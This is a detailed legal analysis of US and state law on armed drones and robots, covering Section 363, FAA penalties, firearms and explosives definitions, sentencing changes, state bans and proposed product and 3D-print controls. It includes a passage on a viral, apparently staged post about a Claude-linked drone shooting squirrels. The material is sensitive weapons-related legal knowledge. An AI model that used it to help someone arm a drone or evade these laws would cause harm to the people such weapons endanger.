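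Paterson and Khalil set out a fuller program in March 2026 for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in a project funded by the Australian Federal Police. They want to ban the sale of drones that lack working safety features, above all Remote ID and geofencing. Government inspectors would verify the features instead of trusting the manufacturer. Customs officers would treat drones without them as contraband, and distributors who sold uncertified models would face substantial penalties.

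Their main evidence against trusting manufacturers is DJI, which they say holds about 70 percent of the global consumer market. In November 2025 the company announced that it would stop using geofencing to block flights in restricted areas worldwide. Its drones would instead warn pilots and let them decide whether to fly. A company can remove a voluntary safety feature through a software update, as DJI largely did with geofencing.

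Paterson and Khalil accept that a determined user can disable both features, but argue that the features still help security staff tell lawful drones from potential threats. If almost every lawful drone identifies itself and stays away from a power station, guards can treat a drone beside the fence that doesn't identify itself as potentially hostile, without first having to rule out a lost hobbyist. This works even if attackers disable the features, but only if nearly everyone else uses them, which is far from the case in the United States. Most of the lightest drones are exempt from registration, and the Remote ID requirement covers most registered drones, so many drones that don't identify themselves will be harmless.

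The effect would also take years to build up, because a condition of sale applies only to new drones, and most drones people already own would keep flying as they are.

A single country can't easily impose these conditions, because manufacturers will design for the least restrictive large market and buyers can order from abroad. Paterson and Khalil therefore want the main markets to adopt common technical standards and recognize one another's certificates, so that a company would have to comply or lose access to all of them. They compare this to Australia's age limits for social media, which apply to any platform operating in the country, wherever it is based. They expect trouble over the cost of customs inspections and market surveillance, and they worry that governments would settle on the weakest standard that everyone could accept.

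The US government has already given up some of its influence over DJI, the largest drone manufacturer. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added DJI to a list that blocks US sales of its new products. DJI therefore has little reason to build new models to an American standard, although it would still want access to Europe, Japan and Australia.

Even perfect sales controls would miss parts that people make at home. Paterson and Khalil argue that 3D printing lowers the cost, time and expertise needed to modify a drone, though they don't think it transforms what a drone can do. They propose an international database of prohibited designs for printed drone components, which governments would share through existing counterterrorism arrangements. Websites that host designs would use the database to remove prohibited files. Printers and the software that prepares designs for printing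 could also block those files. Printer manufacturers that declined to take part would lose access to the participating markets.

Supporters of new drone controls point to existing controls on 3D-printed guns. After pressure from the US government, Thingiverse, the largest site for printable designs, began scanning uploads for prohibited files. One company has built a filter for guns into its printer software. Australia and the United Kingdom have gone further by making it a crime to possess the digital blueprints for a gun.

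The comparison with guns is the weakest part of the proposal. Most drone parts lack the single obvious purpose that a printed gun part usually has. A mount that lets a rescue drone carry a life preserver may look much like one intended for misuse. Paterson and Khalil recognize that many printed components have legitimate recreational and commercial uses and warn that excessive regulation "risks alienating hobbyists and stifling innovation", so they reject sweeping restrictions and want the list to be narrow. But they don't give a test for deciding which designs belong on it. A very short list would do little, because people can alter a file or draw a new one, and a long list would restrict the builders they want to spare.

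Hobbyists would bear other costs that the brief doesn't estimate. Someone who builds a single FPV drone from parts has no staff to handle certification. Regulators could exempt home-built aircraft, but that would leave a gap for the most skilled attackers. They could instead require each builder to obtain a certificate, but few would consider it worth the money for a drone they may soon crash.

### What the two sides would need to find out

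Much of the disagreement between these reformers and the defenders of open access is about facts, but some is about values, such as how much inconvenience a million innocent owners should accept to stop one attack.

Gun-rights writers say that new bills repeat existing bans, while the Justice Department calls the existing offenses "fragmentary and inadequate". Whether existing law is enough probably depends on the weapon. Federal law already requires people to register bombs, grenades and similar destructive devices, so attaching one to a drone will often add a second crime to one already committed. But flying a drone with an ordinary handgun mounted on it may bring only the civil fine under Section 363. The case for a new federal felony therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous situations are like the handgun example, where existing criminal law may not apply.

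The two sides also disagree about how common attacks are. Stanley stresses that malicious flights are rare. Paterson and Khalil stress that violent plots are increasing, though they also say that domestic extremists' attempts to use drones as weapons have "so far fallen short". In 2016 the FBI's director told Congress that someone would use a drone to attack a vulnerable target in the United States, such as a mass gathering. Hardee and Torphy listed several plots and smaller crimes since then, but no mass-casualty attack.

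Reported drone incursions and sightings at federal prisons rose from 23 in 2018 to 479 in 2024. Staff would have reported more drones even if the number of flights had stayed the same, because the Bureau of Prisons only adopted a formal reporting policy in 2018 and installed detection systems at 64 of its 121 facilities between 2021 and 2024. The number of flights has probably still risen a lot, since prosecutors keep finding organized smuggling groups, but these figures don't show by how much.

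The case for controls on products and files is stronger if software now handles most of the arming and flying of a drone, because far more people could then do it. If those tasks still take expertise, few people can do them, and police can concentrate on that group. Paterson and Khalil argue that AI-assisted navigation and object recognition reduce the skill an operator needs. They also say that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding ability and specialist knowledge, but an attacker doesn't need to develop it if a free version written by somebody else is good enough. The argument therefore depends more on how good those free versions are, and at which tasks, than on how hard they were to create.

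Finally, reformers and their opponents disagree about whether controls would bind anyone who means harm. Hardee and Torphy conceded part of the opponents' point when they told the senators that legislation alone "will not eliminate the threats". A skilled builder with a stock of parts could ignore every rule on the sale of finished drones, but an impulsive buyer would have to find out how to disable the safety features. An offense of arming a drone would also affect the two differently. The skilled builder may have an armed drone for months, which gives police longer to find it, while the impulsive buyer may attach the weapon an hour before using it.

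## What US aviation law forbids

Section 363, the federal ban on flying armed drones, has three clauses. The first contains the ban, the second takes its definition of a dangerous weapon from federal criminal law, and the third sets the civil penalty. Rupprecht Law, an aviation attorney's website, reproduces the full text. Representative Michael Burgess of Texas proposed nearly the same text in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115–25* (2017), a year before Section 363 became law.

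### The ban, clause by clause

The ban applies to a person who "operates" an armed drone, so it does not cover building, owning or selling one. Federal aviation law elsewhere defines operating an aircraft as using it for air navigation, which includes causing or authorizing a flight. If a court read Section 363 the same way, a person who launched a self-flying drone and then left it unattended would still be operating it. The definition of an unmanned aircraft in *Chapter 448* of the U.S. Code supports this reading, because an aircraft qualifies if nobody on board could intervene directly, whether or not someone is controlling it remotely.

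That definition also limits the ban to aircraft, but it sets no minimum weight, so the ban covers even drones too light to need registration.

The words "equipped or armed" make the ban broader than "armed" alone would, since a forester's drone can be equipped with a fire-starting device without being armed in the ordinary sense. The FAA doesn't have to show that the weapon was fired or that the operator meant harm. On its face, the text doesn't require the operator to have known the weapon was there either, though the Justice Department's draft offense would.

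The definition of a dangerous weapon covers weapons, devices and any "material, or substance, animate or inanimate" that is used to cause, or could readily cause, death or serious injury. The maker's purpose therefore doesn't determine whether an item qualifies. Congress wrote the definition for a law against bringing weapons into federal buildings, which explains its one exception, a pocket knife with a blade shorter than two and a half inches.

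The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) lists guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples of things not to attach to a drone. The agency's *LOA A130, Authorization to Operate an Unmanned Aircraft System* (2023), a notice to its inspectors, also classifies aerial ignition systems, which fire crews use to start controlled burns, as dangerous weapons. The same notice calls such a system "a non-lethal weapon". Rupprecht Law regards this as an unintended consequence of the ban, along with the ban's effect on avalanche control, some drones that attack other drones, and flamethrowers that clear debris from power lines. The ban also affects defense contractors who want to test weapons in the United States.

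The $25,000 in the third clause is out of date. Federal agencies adjust civil penalties for inflation, and the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) raised the Section 363 maximum to $31,207. That amount still applies, because a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the inflation figure for the next increase, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office. The Department's other maximums show roughly how seriously Congress took each kind of conduct:

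| Conduct | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
|---|---|
| Flying a drone equipped with a dangerous weapon | $31,207 |
| Aiming a laser pointer at an aircraft | $32,646 |
| Knowingly or recklessly disrupting wildfire, police or emergency work with a drone | $26,116 |
| Breaking the law on transporting hazardous materials | $102,348 |
| The same, if it causes death, severe injury or major damage | $238,809 |

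The maximum civil penalty for hazardous-materials violations rises if somebody gets hurt, but the maximum for arming a drone does not. Someone who flew explosives could therefore face a larger civil penalty for transporting them than for arming the aircraft.

The FAA often warns drone operators of fines of up to $75,000 per violation, but in the Department's table that general maximum applies to violators other than individuals and small businesses. The general maximums for individuals are $1,875 and $17,062. Section 363 is one of the more expensive aviation rules for a hobbyist to break, but its penalty is civil, so a violation cannot by itself lead to prison.

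### Indoor flights and drones that ram

Section 363 doesn't specify where the drone must be flying, but the FAA has generally treated flights inside buildings as outside its rules, since its job is to keep the national airspace safe. Someone flying an armed drone in a warehouse would argue that an aviation statute should not apply where no airplane could fly. The FAA could reply that the statute forbids operating an armed unmanned aircraft, and that a drone in a warehouse is still an unmanned aircraft.

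The FAA has the better argument on the wording, but no court appears to have ruled on it. Judge Meyer's doubts in the Haughwout case about FAA power over a family's backyard would be stronger inside a house. But he was considering the agency's general authority in 2016, before Congress specifically banned armed drones.

Section 363 probably does not cover a drone that only rams, although the FAA's rule against careless or reckless flying does. The words "equipped or armed with" suggest a weapon attached to the aircraft, not the aircraft itself. An FAA lawyer could argue that a heavy, fast drone is itself a device readily capable of causing serious injury, but that reading would make it illegal to fly many ordinary large drones. The Justice Department seems to have noticed the gap, since its 2022 draft dealt with ramming in a separate offense.

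Both questions apply to drones designed for schools. EFF wrote in June 2026 that Campus Guardian Angel, the company behind the trials planned in Georgia and Florida, designed its drones to swarm a school shooter, crash into them and spray irritants. If a drone only distracted and rammed the shooter, the company could argue that the drone carried no weapon. Irritant spray weakens that argument because the definition covers substances, but the FAA would still have to show that the spray is readily capable of causing serious injury.

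### Who has permission to fly one

Section 363 sets no standard for deciding whom the FAA should authorize. Under the standard the FAA created for aerial ignition, an applicant must be able to fly the equipment safely and securely. The applicant needs an agricultural aircraft certificate (the FAA counts forest preservation as agriculture) and an exemption from some of the rules that go with it. The drone must be registered, and the pilot must hold an FAA certificate and pass a test that includes the ignition system.

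The permission covers only prescribed burns and wildfire work over sparsely populated land that a government agency has secured and approved for this use. At least one observer must help watch the drone, which must also carry a locating device. The applicant should show in a demonstration flight that the system stops dispensing when the radio link fails. These conditions address the risk of losing an armed drone, which Tom Fuentes, the former FBI official, raised about the "flying gun". The 2023 notice expired after a year, and the FAA planned to move its contents into the standing handbook for inspectors.

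Drone Amplified, whose ignition system the FAA used as an example in its notice, worked with two explosives suppliers to develop MONTIS, an explosive-carrying drone system for avalanche crews. DroneLife (2026) reported its FAA clearance in July. The company said the drone would keep crews out of avalanche paths. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption*, the company had sought relief from a separate rule against carrying hazardous materials. It would also have needed authorization under Section 363, because explosives plainly meet the definition. These are professional jobs otherwise done from a helicopter or on foot, and they offer little precedent for a homeowner who wants an armed drone for self-defense.

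In the FAA's view, police need permission too. Its 2023 notice directed government operators to a different office for Section 363 authorizations, which implies that the ban applies to them. A police department that flew an armed drone without authorization would break federal law, even in North Dakota, where a 2015 state law permits non-lethal weapons on police drones (VentureBeat, 2019). *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), an EFF article, therefore overstates the case for drones when it says that no laws protect Americans from police using armed drones and robots. But Section 363 doesn't cover ground robots, and nothing in it would stop the FAA from authorizing every police department that asked.

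### The 2026 bill for police drones

The *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026*, which Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced in the U.S. Senate in April, would reaffirm Section 363 and order the FAA to start a trial of police drones with "nonlethal" weapons within two months of enactment. Every drone in the trial would have to be made in the United States. After the trial, the FAA would report to a House committee and begin writing a rule that would let it approve such drones for police, as well as manufacturers' tests and demonstrations.

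The bill defines a nonlethal weapon as one explicitly designed, and mainly used, to incapacitate people while minimizing deaths and permanent injuries, with effects meant to be reversible. Senator Jim Justice gave a taser as an example. The definition includes such weapons even if they count as dangerous weapons under Section 363.

The bill would let police use these drones only in an "active shooter event", in which someone is unlawfully killing people or trying to, with a firearm or explosives, and would remain a threat to life without an immediate use of force. The senator's announcement mentions hostage events, but the bill would not cover a gunman who holds hostages without trying to kill anyone. It also would not cover an attacker with a knife.

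The FAA can already authorize police under Section 363, so the bill would mainly require the agency to create a procedure for doing so. That procedure might not come soon, because the bill sets a deadline for starting the trial but none for ending it, and work on a permanent rule begins only after the report on the trial. The bill also has no provision on armed drones for private citizens, apart from the manufacturers.

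Its trial would assess how well the drones work in indoor shootings. That suggests the drafters assumed police need FAA approval indoors too, which somewhat supports the broader reading of Section 363.

EFF opposes arming police drones even with less-lethal weapons. It argues that a small drone might provoke a shooter to fire toward people fleeing behind it, and that demonstrations against stationary mannequins prove little about a real attack. Axon, a police supplier, paused its work on taser-equipped drones for schools after a national backlash. Representatives Troy Nehls and Don Davis introduced a House version of the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, LegiScan's *US SB4309* (2026) still listed it as referred to an aviation subcommittee.

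### The ordinary flight rules

A drone with no weapon on it still has to follow the FAA's general rules. For drones under 55 pounds, the main set is Part 107, which covers everyone who doesn't qualify for the recreational exception, not only businesses. The pilot must earn a certificate by passing an exam, register the drone, keep it in sight and normally stay below 400 feet.

Part 107 has its own versions of the two rules that came up in 2015, which forbid reckless flying and hazardous drops. The drop rule forbids only drops that create a hazard, so a pilot may drop a life preserver to a swimmer but not a brick into a crowd. Part 107 also forbids carrying hazardous materials, which would rule out most explosives and fuels. According to Rupprecht Law, the FAA has granted many exemptions from that ban, typically to operators who spray crops with pesticides.

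Until 2018, federal law largely kept the FAA from making rules for model aircraft. Congress repealed that restriction in the same act that contains Section 363, as AIN's *Widesweeping UAS Provisions in New FAA Law* (2018) reported. The exception that replaced it lets people fly purely for fun without a Part 107 certificate. They must follow a recognized hobby organization's safety guidelines, pass a short test, keep the drone in sight, give way to crewed aircraft and respect height and airspace limits. A pilot who breaks any of these conditions must comply with Part 107.

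Neither set of rules permits carrying a weapon. Section 363 applies to any "person", so a hobbyist who meets every condition of the recreational exception still breaks federal law by flying a drone with a handgun on board.

### How often the FAA enforces the ban

No public count of Section 363 cases appears to exist, so we can't know how many the FAA has brought or what penalties it has collected. The agency's announcements cover drone violations in general. FAA (2024) reported proposing $341,413 in penalties against 27 people between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600 each. A later FAA announcement listed 18 fines, from $1,771 to $36,770, for flights from 2023 to 2025. The largest was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, none of the 18 pilots held a Part 107 certificate or had registered the drone as required.

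The FAA can seek much larger penalties when it counts each flight separately. FAA (2026) proposed a $289,215 penalty, or about $19,000 a flight, against Gorge Drones, a company in Washington State, for allegedly spreading fertilizer on 15 occasions without an agricultural certificate, using an unregistered drone that had no airworthiness certificate. At the Section 363 maximum, 15 flights with a gun attached to the drone could bring a penalty of $468,105.

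The FAA has become stricter about drone violations. Until January 2026, it could settle a careless pilot's case with a "compliance action", which imposes no penalty, if the pilot was willing and able to follow the rules. A new enforcement bulletin requires its staff to take legal action whenever a drone flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime.

In April the FAA added a fast settlement program (Federal Register, 2026). First-time violators can accept a reduced penalty within ten days if they give up their right to appeal. The program excludes cases involving "weaponized drones", which must go through the usual investigation and review by FAA lawyers.

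The bulletin's categories do not clearly cover someone who fires a weapon from a drone over remote private land without endangering anyone. The flight still violates Section 363, but the FAA may have more discretion over whether to pursue it.

### The drone that supposedly shot squirrels

In May 2026 an X user claimed to have connected Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to a quadcopter carrying a gas-powered pellet pistol. The drone supposedly hunted squirrels in the user's yard while the user was at work, and sent back videos of its kills. The post drew more than 590,000 views in a week, according to DroneXL's *FAA Law Makes That Viral “Claude Squirrel-Hunting Drone” Illegal Three Times Over*.

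If the flights were real, they almost certainly violated Section 363, because the machine is an aircraft and the pistol was attached to it. The owner's absence would be a weak defense, since they had set the drone up to fly and the law doesn't require anyone to be steering.

The best defense would be that a pellet gun isn't a dangerous weapon. The FAA would have to show that this gun could readily cause serious bodily injury. It probably could, because federal criminal law counts lasting loss of the use of an organ as serious injury, and a pellet can blind an eye. Still, DroneXL's claim that a pellet gun meets the definition "without trouble" is a little too confident.

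FAA permission for a backyard hunt was very unlikely. DroneXL writes that authorizations for armed drones have gone almost exclusively to crop sprayers, but it seems to be confusing these with exemptions from the hazardous-materials rule. Neither approval would have covered such a hunt.

The flights would have been illegal even without the pistol. Both Part 107 and the recreational exception require someone to keep the drone in sight, and the owner was at work. Firing pellets around a neighborhood with nobody watching could also count as reckless flying. The rule on dropped objects adds little, because a fired pellet probably doesn't count as "dropped".

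The Airborne Hunting Act of 1971 is the only federal law in this example that could send the owner to prison. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $5,000 fine, and the government can also seize the gun and the aircraft. DroneXL describes the Act as forbidding anyone to shoot or harass an animal from an aircraft, but the shooting clause covers a person who shoots "while airborne in an aircraft", and the owner of this drone was on the ground. Prosecutors would have a stronger case under the clause against using an aircraft to harass animals, which lacks that phrase. The Act also punishes anyone who knowingly takes part in using an aircraft for a forbidden purpose, but a defense lawyer could argue that shooting by remote control is not one of those purposes.

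The Act exempts people with a state or federal permit to protect land, livestock, wildlife or crops, so some ranchers can lawfully shoot wild pigs from helicopters. The squirrel hunter did not mention a permit, but told critics that the squirrels were invasive. The Act protects any "bird, fish, or other animal", including pests.

The post was probably staged. DroneXL noticed that the window supposedly showing the tracking program contained garbled text that could not run as code. The targeting display showed a lock on a squirrel at a confidence of 0.37, which is very low for a decision to fire. The user also cheerfully agreed to increasingly absurd suggestions in the replies, as someone looking for attention might. The drone could still have been real even if the screenshot was faked. But if it never flew, its owner broke none of these federal rules, because they all require an aircraft in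 use. The FAA would have to prove a flight before it could collect a penalty, and these screenshots are poor evidence of one.

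## What US firearms, explosives and criminal law reach

Unlike Section 363, which applies to an armed drone because it flies, federal firearms law applies to a weapon because of what the weapon is. For most purposes, it makes no difference whether the weapon is in a holster or mounted on a drone or ground robot. A lawful handgun attached to a machine is still a lawful handgun, unless the change turns it into a type of weapon that the law treats more strictly.

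### What counts as a firearm

The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as any weapon that will "expel a projectile by the action of an explosive", is designed to do so, or can readily be converted to do so. The definition also includes silencers, destructive devices and a gun's frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), but not antiques. The propellant in a cartridge counts as an explosive, so the handgun on Austin Haughwout's drone was a firearm. A pellet pistol uses compressed gas, so the one on the supposed squirrel-hunting drone was probably a dangerous weapon under aviation law but not a firearm under federal gun law. A flamethrower like the one in Haughwout's second video isn't a firearm either, because it sprays burning fuel instead of firing a projectile.

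ATF classifies a device by what it does. The BolaWrap 150 shoots a Kevlar tether at 400 to 500 feet per second to restrain a person. ATF ruled that it was not a "weapon", and therefore not a firearm, because it is ineffective at disabling people through pain or injury. That reasoning doesn't depend on who or what is holding the device, so ATF would probably classify a BolaWrap on a police drone the same way.

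The usual gun laws apply to a firearm mounted on a machine. People with felony convictions generally may not possess a firearm, and courts treat the power and intention to control a gun as possession, even from a distance. A felon steering an armed robot would therefore possess the gun on it. A dealer selling an armed robot would need to run a background check, as with any other gun sale. Anyone who uses a firearm during a federal crime of violence or drug trafficking faces at least five extra years in prison, or ten if the gun is fired.

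Mounting a gun can still raise a classification problem. Federal law defines a handgun partly as a gun designed to be fired with one hand. *ATF Interpretive Change Restricts Handgun Imports and May Require NFA Registration*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes letters in which ATF told companies that guns too long or heavy for one hand were not handguns. A gun designed for a machine to fire would not fit the definition either. It would still be a firearm and might fall under the National Firearms Act of 1934, which requires owners to register the kinds of weapon that Congress considered especially dangerous.

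The National Firearms Act has a catch-all category, "any other weapon", for certain concealable guns. ATF's position is that adding a vertical front grip to a pistol can move it into this category, because the pistol is no longer designed to be fired with one hand. The agency could in theory argue the same about a pistol mounted on a small drone. The owner would answer that the pistol itself hasn't changed and that a drone carrying a gun is hard to conceal on a person. ATF also said informally in 2015 that the "flying gun" did not appear to violate the law, which favors the owner.

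### Guns that fire by switch or by software

If mounting a gun on a machine changes its legal classification, it most likely becomes a "machinegun". Federal law defines a machinegun as a weapon that automatically fires two or more shots, without manual reloading, for each "single function of the trigger". According to ATF's *Revising Machine Gun Definition in Response to Supreme Court Decision* (2026), the term also covers the frame of such a gun, certain conversion parts, and any collection of parts in a person's possession that could be assembled into one. Private citizens may not possess a machinegun unless someone lawfully owned it before May 1986, and unlawful possession carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison.

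A mounted handgun probably keeps its original classification if it fires only one shot each time its owner gives a command. If a single command starts continuous fire, the owner may have turned a lawful pistol into a machinegun.

ATF does not appear to have published a ruling on a gun fired remotely from a drone or robot. Its closest rulings concern other unusual triggers. Ruling 2004-5 classified the minigun, which uses an electric motor to turn its barrels, as a machinegun. According to ATF's *Firearms rulings*, Ruling 2006-2 covers devices that, after one pull of the trigger, fire automatically until the shooter lets go or runs out of ammunition.

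Two appeals courts have also held that a switch can count as a trigger. In *United States v. Fleischli* (2002), the defendant argued that his minigun had no trigger because an electric switch fired it. The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument and treated whatever starts the firing sequence as the trigger. *United States v. Camp* (2003) concerned a semiautomatic rifle with a motorized attachment that repeatedly worked the rifle's own trigger. The Fifth Circuit held that the motor's switch was the real trigger, so one press produced many shots.

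These decisions make it risky to rely on the argument that a button on a drone controller isn't a trigger. But they came before *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a rifle with a non-mechanical bump stock is not a machinegun. A bump stock uses the rifle's recoil to knock the trigger against the shooter's finger repeatedly, but the Court reasoned that the trigger still works once for every shot. In May 2026 ATF removed the rule that *Cargill* had overturned. The deleted text defined a single function of the trigger as one pull "and analogous motions", a phrase that would have helped the government argue that pressing a button counts. ATF now relies on the statute and court decisions.

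The hardest case is software that decides to fire several shots after a person switches it on. The owner could cite *Cargill* and argue that the gun's trigger moves separately for each shot. The government could cite *Camp* and argue that the command to switch on the system is the trigger, because the person does nothing more. *Cargill* also held that a bump stock doesn't fire "automatically" because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward by hand, but that reasoning would help the system's owner very little. The government seems to have the better argument when one command leads straight to a burst of fire. The result is much less clear if the system patrols for hours and fires single shots at separate targets.

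### Why explosives change the answer

The definition of a destructive device covers explosive, incendiary and poison-gas bombs, grenades, mines and similar devices. It also covers rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, missiles with an explosive charge of more than a quarter ounce, and most guns with a bore wider than half an inch. Parts designed or intended for making such a device also count if they can be readily assembled into one. The definition excludes anything neither designed nor redesigned as a weapon, so the charges avalanche crews use to bring down snow would normally fall outside it.

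An ordinary handgun has too narrow a bore to be a destructive device. A bomb is a destructive device whether or not it is attached to a drone. The drone may also become part of the device, because prosecutors could argue that an aircraft built to fly into a target with explosives on board is a missile or something similar. This is one of the few cases in federal weapons law where what carries a weapon could affect how it is classified.

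The National Firearms Act requires people to get ATF's approval before making a destructive device. Making or possessing an unregistered one carries up to ten years in prison. Under other federal laws, manufacturing explosives without a license also carries up to ten years, and buyers generally need a license or permit, with exemptions for items such as consumer fireworks. A person who damages commercial property with an explosive faces between five and 20 years.

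These laws are very useful to police because they apply before an attack. If officers search a garage and find an unregistered bomb beside a boxed drone, they can arrest the owner for the bomb without proving that anyone planned to fly it on the drone. A lawful handgun beside the same drone would not by itself be grounds for arrest.

Prosecutors can also use the federal law on weapons of mass destruction, which defines them to include every destructive device, even a single grenade. The law prohibits using such a weapon without lawful authority against people or property in the United States, or threatening, attempting or conspiring to do so, if the offense has a connection to interstate commerce. The maximum penalty is life in prison, or death if somebody is killed. In 2024 prosecutors brought this charge against a man who allegedly planned to fly explosives into an electrical substation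 in Nashville. The law does not cover a drone carrying only an ordinary handgun, because such a handgun is not a destructive device.

A drone can be used as a weapon without a gun or a bomb, by crashing it into a target. If the target is a crewed aircraft, a federal statute republished on the website PolicyRisk applies. Knowingly interfering with the aircraft is usually punishable by up to a year in prison, but by up to life if the drone's operator causes or tries to cause death or serious injury. State assault laws commonly treat an ordinary object as a deadly weapon if someone uses it as one, so they would cover ramming a person with a drone or a ground robot.

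### Longer sentences under the SAFER SKIES Act

In December 2025 Congress increased the penalties for crimes that involve drones, but it did not make it a crime to arm one. PolicyRisk's *§124n–1 Penalties* (2026) gives the text of this part of the SAFER SKIES Act. If a person convicted of a felony knowingly operated a drone "during, in relation to, or in furtherance of" the crime, the maximum prison term doubles or rises by five years, whichever is less. A two-year maximum becomes four years, and a ten-year maximum becomes 15. A maximum of life in prison stays the same.

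The increase took effect in January 2026 and applies equally to armed and unarmed drones, including a camera drone that a robber uses as a lookout. Someone who keeps a drone for a planned attack but never flies it doesn't face the increase, although a test flight or a flight to inspect the target might count as furthering the crime. The Act excludes offenses "based solely on the operation of an unmanned aircraft", so the increase probably doesn't apply to a pilot whose only crime is interfering with an airplane.

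Congress separately raised the maximum sentence for smuggling contraband to a prison inmate by five years when the smuggler knowingly uses a drone. The text doesn't settle whether prosecutors can add this increase to the general one for the same smuggling felony. Congress also made a second conviction for knowingly and willfully flying in airspace closed for national defense a felony, with a maximum of five years. A first conviction remains a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year.

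The Act also ordered the U.S. Sentencing Commission to recommend longer sentences in its guidelines for federal judges. The guidelines give each crime an offense level, which is combined with the defendant's criminal record to produce a recommended range. Judges must consider the range but don't have to follow it. In April 2026 the Commission proposed two versions of a new drone guideline in the Federal Register, and it took public comments until June 18. The final version, adopted on August 27, takes effect on March 15, 2027.

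Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the offense level rises by six if the defendant is convicted of an offense to which the Act's general increase applies, or if both sides agree to the adjustment. It rises by four if the crime otherwise involved the use of a drone. Merely possessing a drone doesn't count as use. If another guideline adds levels only for the same drone use, the judge applies whichever provision gives the higher result.

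For a first offender at level 20, the recommended range is 33 to 41 months. Adding four levels raises it to 51 to 63 months, and adding six raises it to 63 to 78 months. The four-level increase could also affect people who have hurt nobody. A first offender convicted of the national-defense airspace misdemeanor starts at level 6, with a range of zero to 6 months. The increase to level 10 raises that range to 6 to 12 months, before any reduction for pleading guilty or having no record.

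The four-level increase may prove more common than the six-level one, which generally depends on proof that the defendant operated the drone. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendment on Unmanned Aircraft* (2026) reports that 113 people were sentenced in cases involving drones in fiscal 2024 and 2025, about 0.1 percent of all federal defendants sentenced. Prison deliveries accounted for 47 percent and border surveillance for 35 percent. The Commission identified the sentenced person as the drone's operator in only a quarter of the cases, and in nearly half the operator was unknown.

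These changes will mostly affect smugglers, because they make up most of the defendants. In the 40 drug-trafficking cases, sentences averaged 79 months, while the guideline minimum averaged 97, so judges may well not impose the new increases in full either.

None of these increases applies to ground robots, so a smuggler who sends drugs to a prison inmate by drone faces a longer maximum sentence than one who sends the same drugs by wheeled robot.

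### State bans on armed drones

Several states banned armed drones before Congress did, but their laws cover different conduct. Wisconsin's 2014 law is titled "Possession of a weaponized drone", but its text reads, "Whoever operates any weaponized drone is guilty of a Class H felony." The mismatch remains in the current statutes published by the Wisconsin Legislature. A defendant caught with an armed drone that had never flown would argue that the title can't create a crime the text doesn't describe, and would probably win. The maximum penalty is six years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to Grieve Law's *Weaponized drone possession Wisconsin (Fines & Penalties)*.

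Wisconsin's law defines a drone as a powered aerial vehicle that uses aerodynamic forces for lift and can fly itself or be piloted remotely. It may be "expendable or recoverable", so an aircraft meant to be destroyed on impact still qualifies. The law doesn't define "weaponized", so it is unclear whether it covers drones that carry pellet guns or irritant sprays, or drones built to ram. Its only exception is for members of the armed forces and National Guard on official duty. On that wording, a Wisconsin police officer who flew an armed drone would commit a felony even with the FAA's permission.

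Other states chose different verbs:

| State | What the law forbids | Does it cover an armed drone that never flew? |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Operating a weaponized drone | Probably not |
| Nevada | Weaponizing a drone, with a higher penalty if the weapon is discharged | Yes |
| Vermont | Equipping a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon, or firing a projectile from a drone | Yes |
| North Carolina | Possessing or using a drone with a weapon attached | Yes |
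| Florida | Possessing or operating a drone with a weapon, firearm, explosive, destructive device or ammunition attached | Yes |

The laws in Nevada, Vermont, North Carolina and Florida come closer than Section 363 to what the Justice Department wanted in 2022, because they let police act while the drone is still on the ground. Florida's law is unusually broad because it covers ammunition, which can't fire on its own. But all four state laws, like Section 363, apply only to aircraft.

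State laws on remote hunting can apply to machines on the ground. In 2005 a Texas website called Live-Shot offered customers the chance to shoot animals on a ranch with a rifle controlled over the internet. Many states responded with bans. California's makes it illegal to shoot a bird or mammal with a gun or other device "accessed via an Internet connection". A law like this could cover a rifle on a robot as well as one on a fixed stand. It wouldn't cover target practice, or a robot that its owner controls by a direct radio link.

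### The Massachusetts robot bill

Massachusetts legislators have proposed a much broader law. Young reports in *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill* that members have filed similar legislation in every session since 2017. The current bill, H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026), covers any "robotic device" that can move or fly and operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it responds to commands, sensor data or both. That includes drones, wheeled robots and robot dogs.

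The bill would ban knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating such a device with a weapon on it. A first offense would carry 18 months to five years in custody, with no probation or parole during the first 18 months. A fourth conviction would carry 10 to 15 years. The bill would also create a separate offense of using a robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain a person. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages and recover legal fees.

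A weapon is any device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure people, such as a firearm, an explosive or a chemical irritant. The school-defense drones that EFF criticized would probably be illegal in Massachusetts because they carry irritant spray. Federal gun law doesn't cover the BolaWrap, but firing one from a robot could break the rule on restraint.

It is less clear whether H.5444 treats flamethrowers as weapons. The original House version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), named them among its examples of weapons, but H.5444 doesn't. The list isn't exhaustive, so a prosecutor could still argue that a flamethrower qualifies. The seller of a flamethrower robot could reply that the device was designed to burn brush and melt snow, and the removal of flamethrowers from the list would support that argument.

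The bill exempts the US military, the state's National Guard and defense companies working within their military contracts. The attorney general could grant waivers to defense companies, and also for education, entertainment or research into preventing robots from being armed. The bill has no exception for self-defense or shooting on one's own land.

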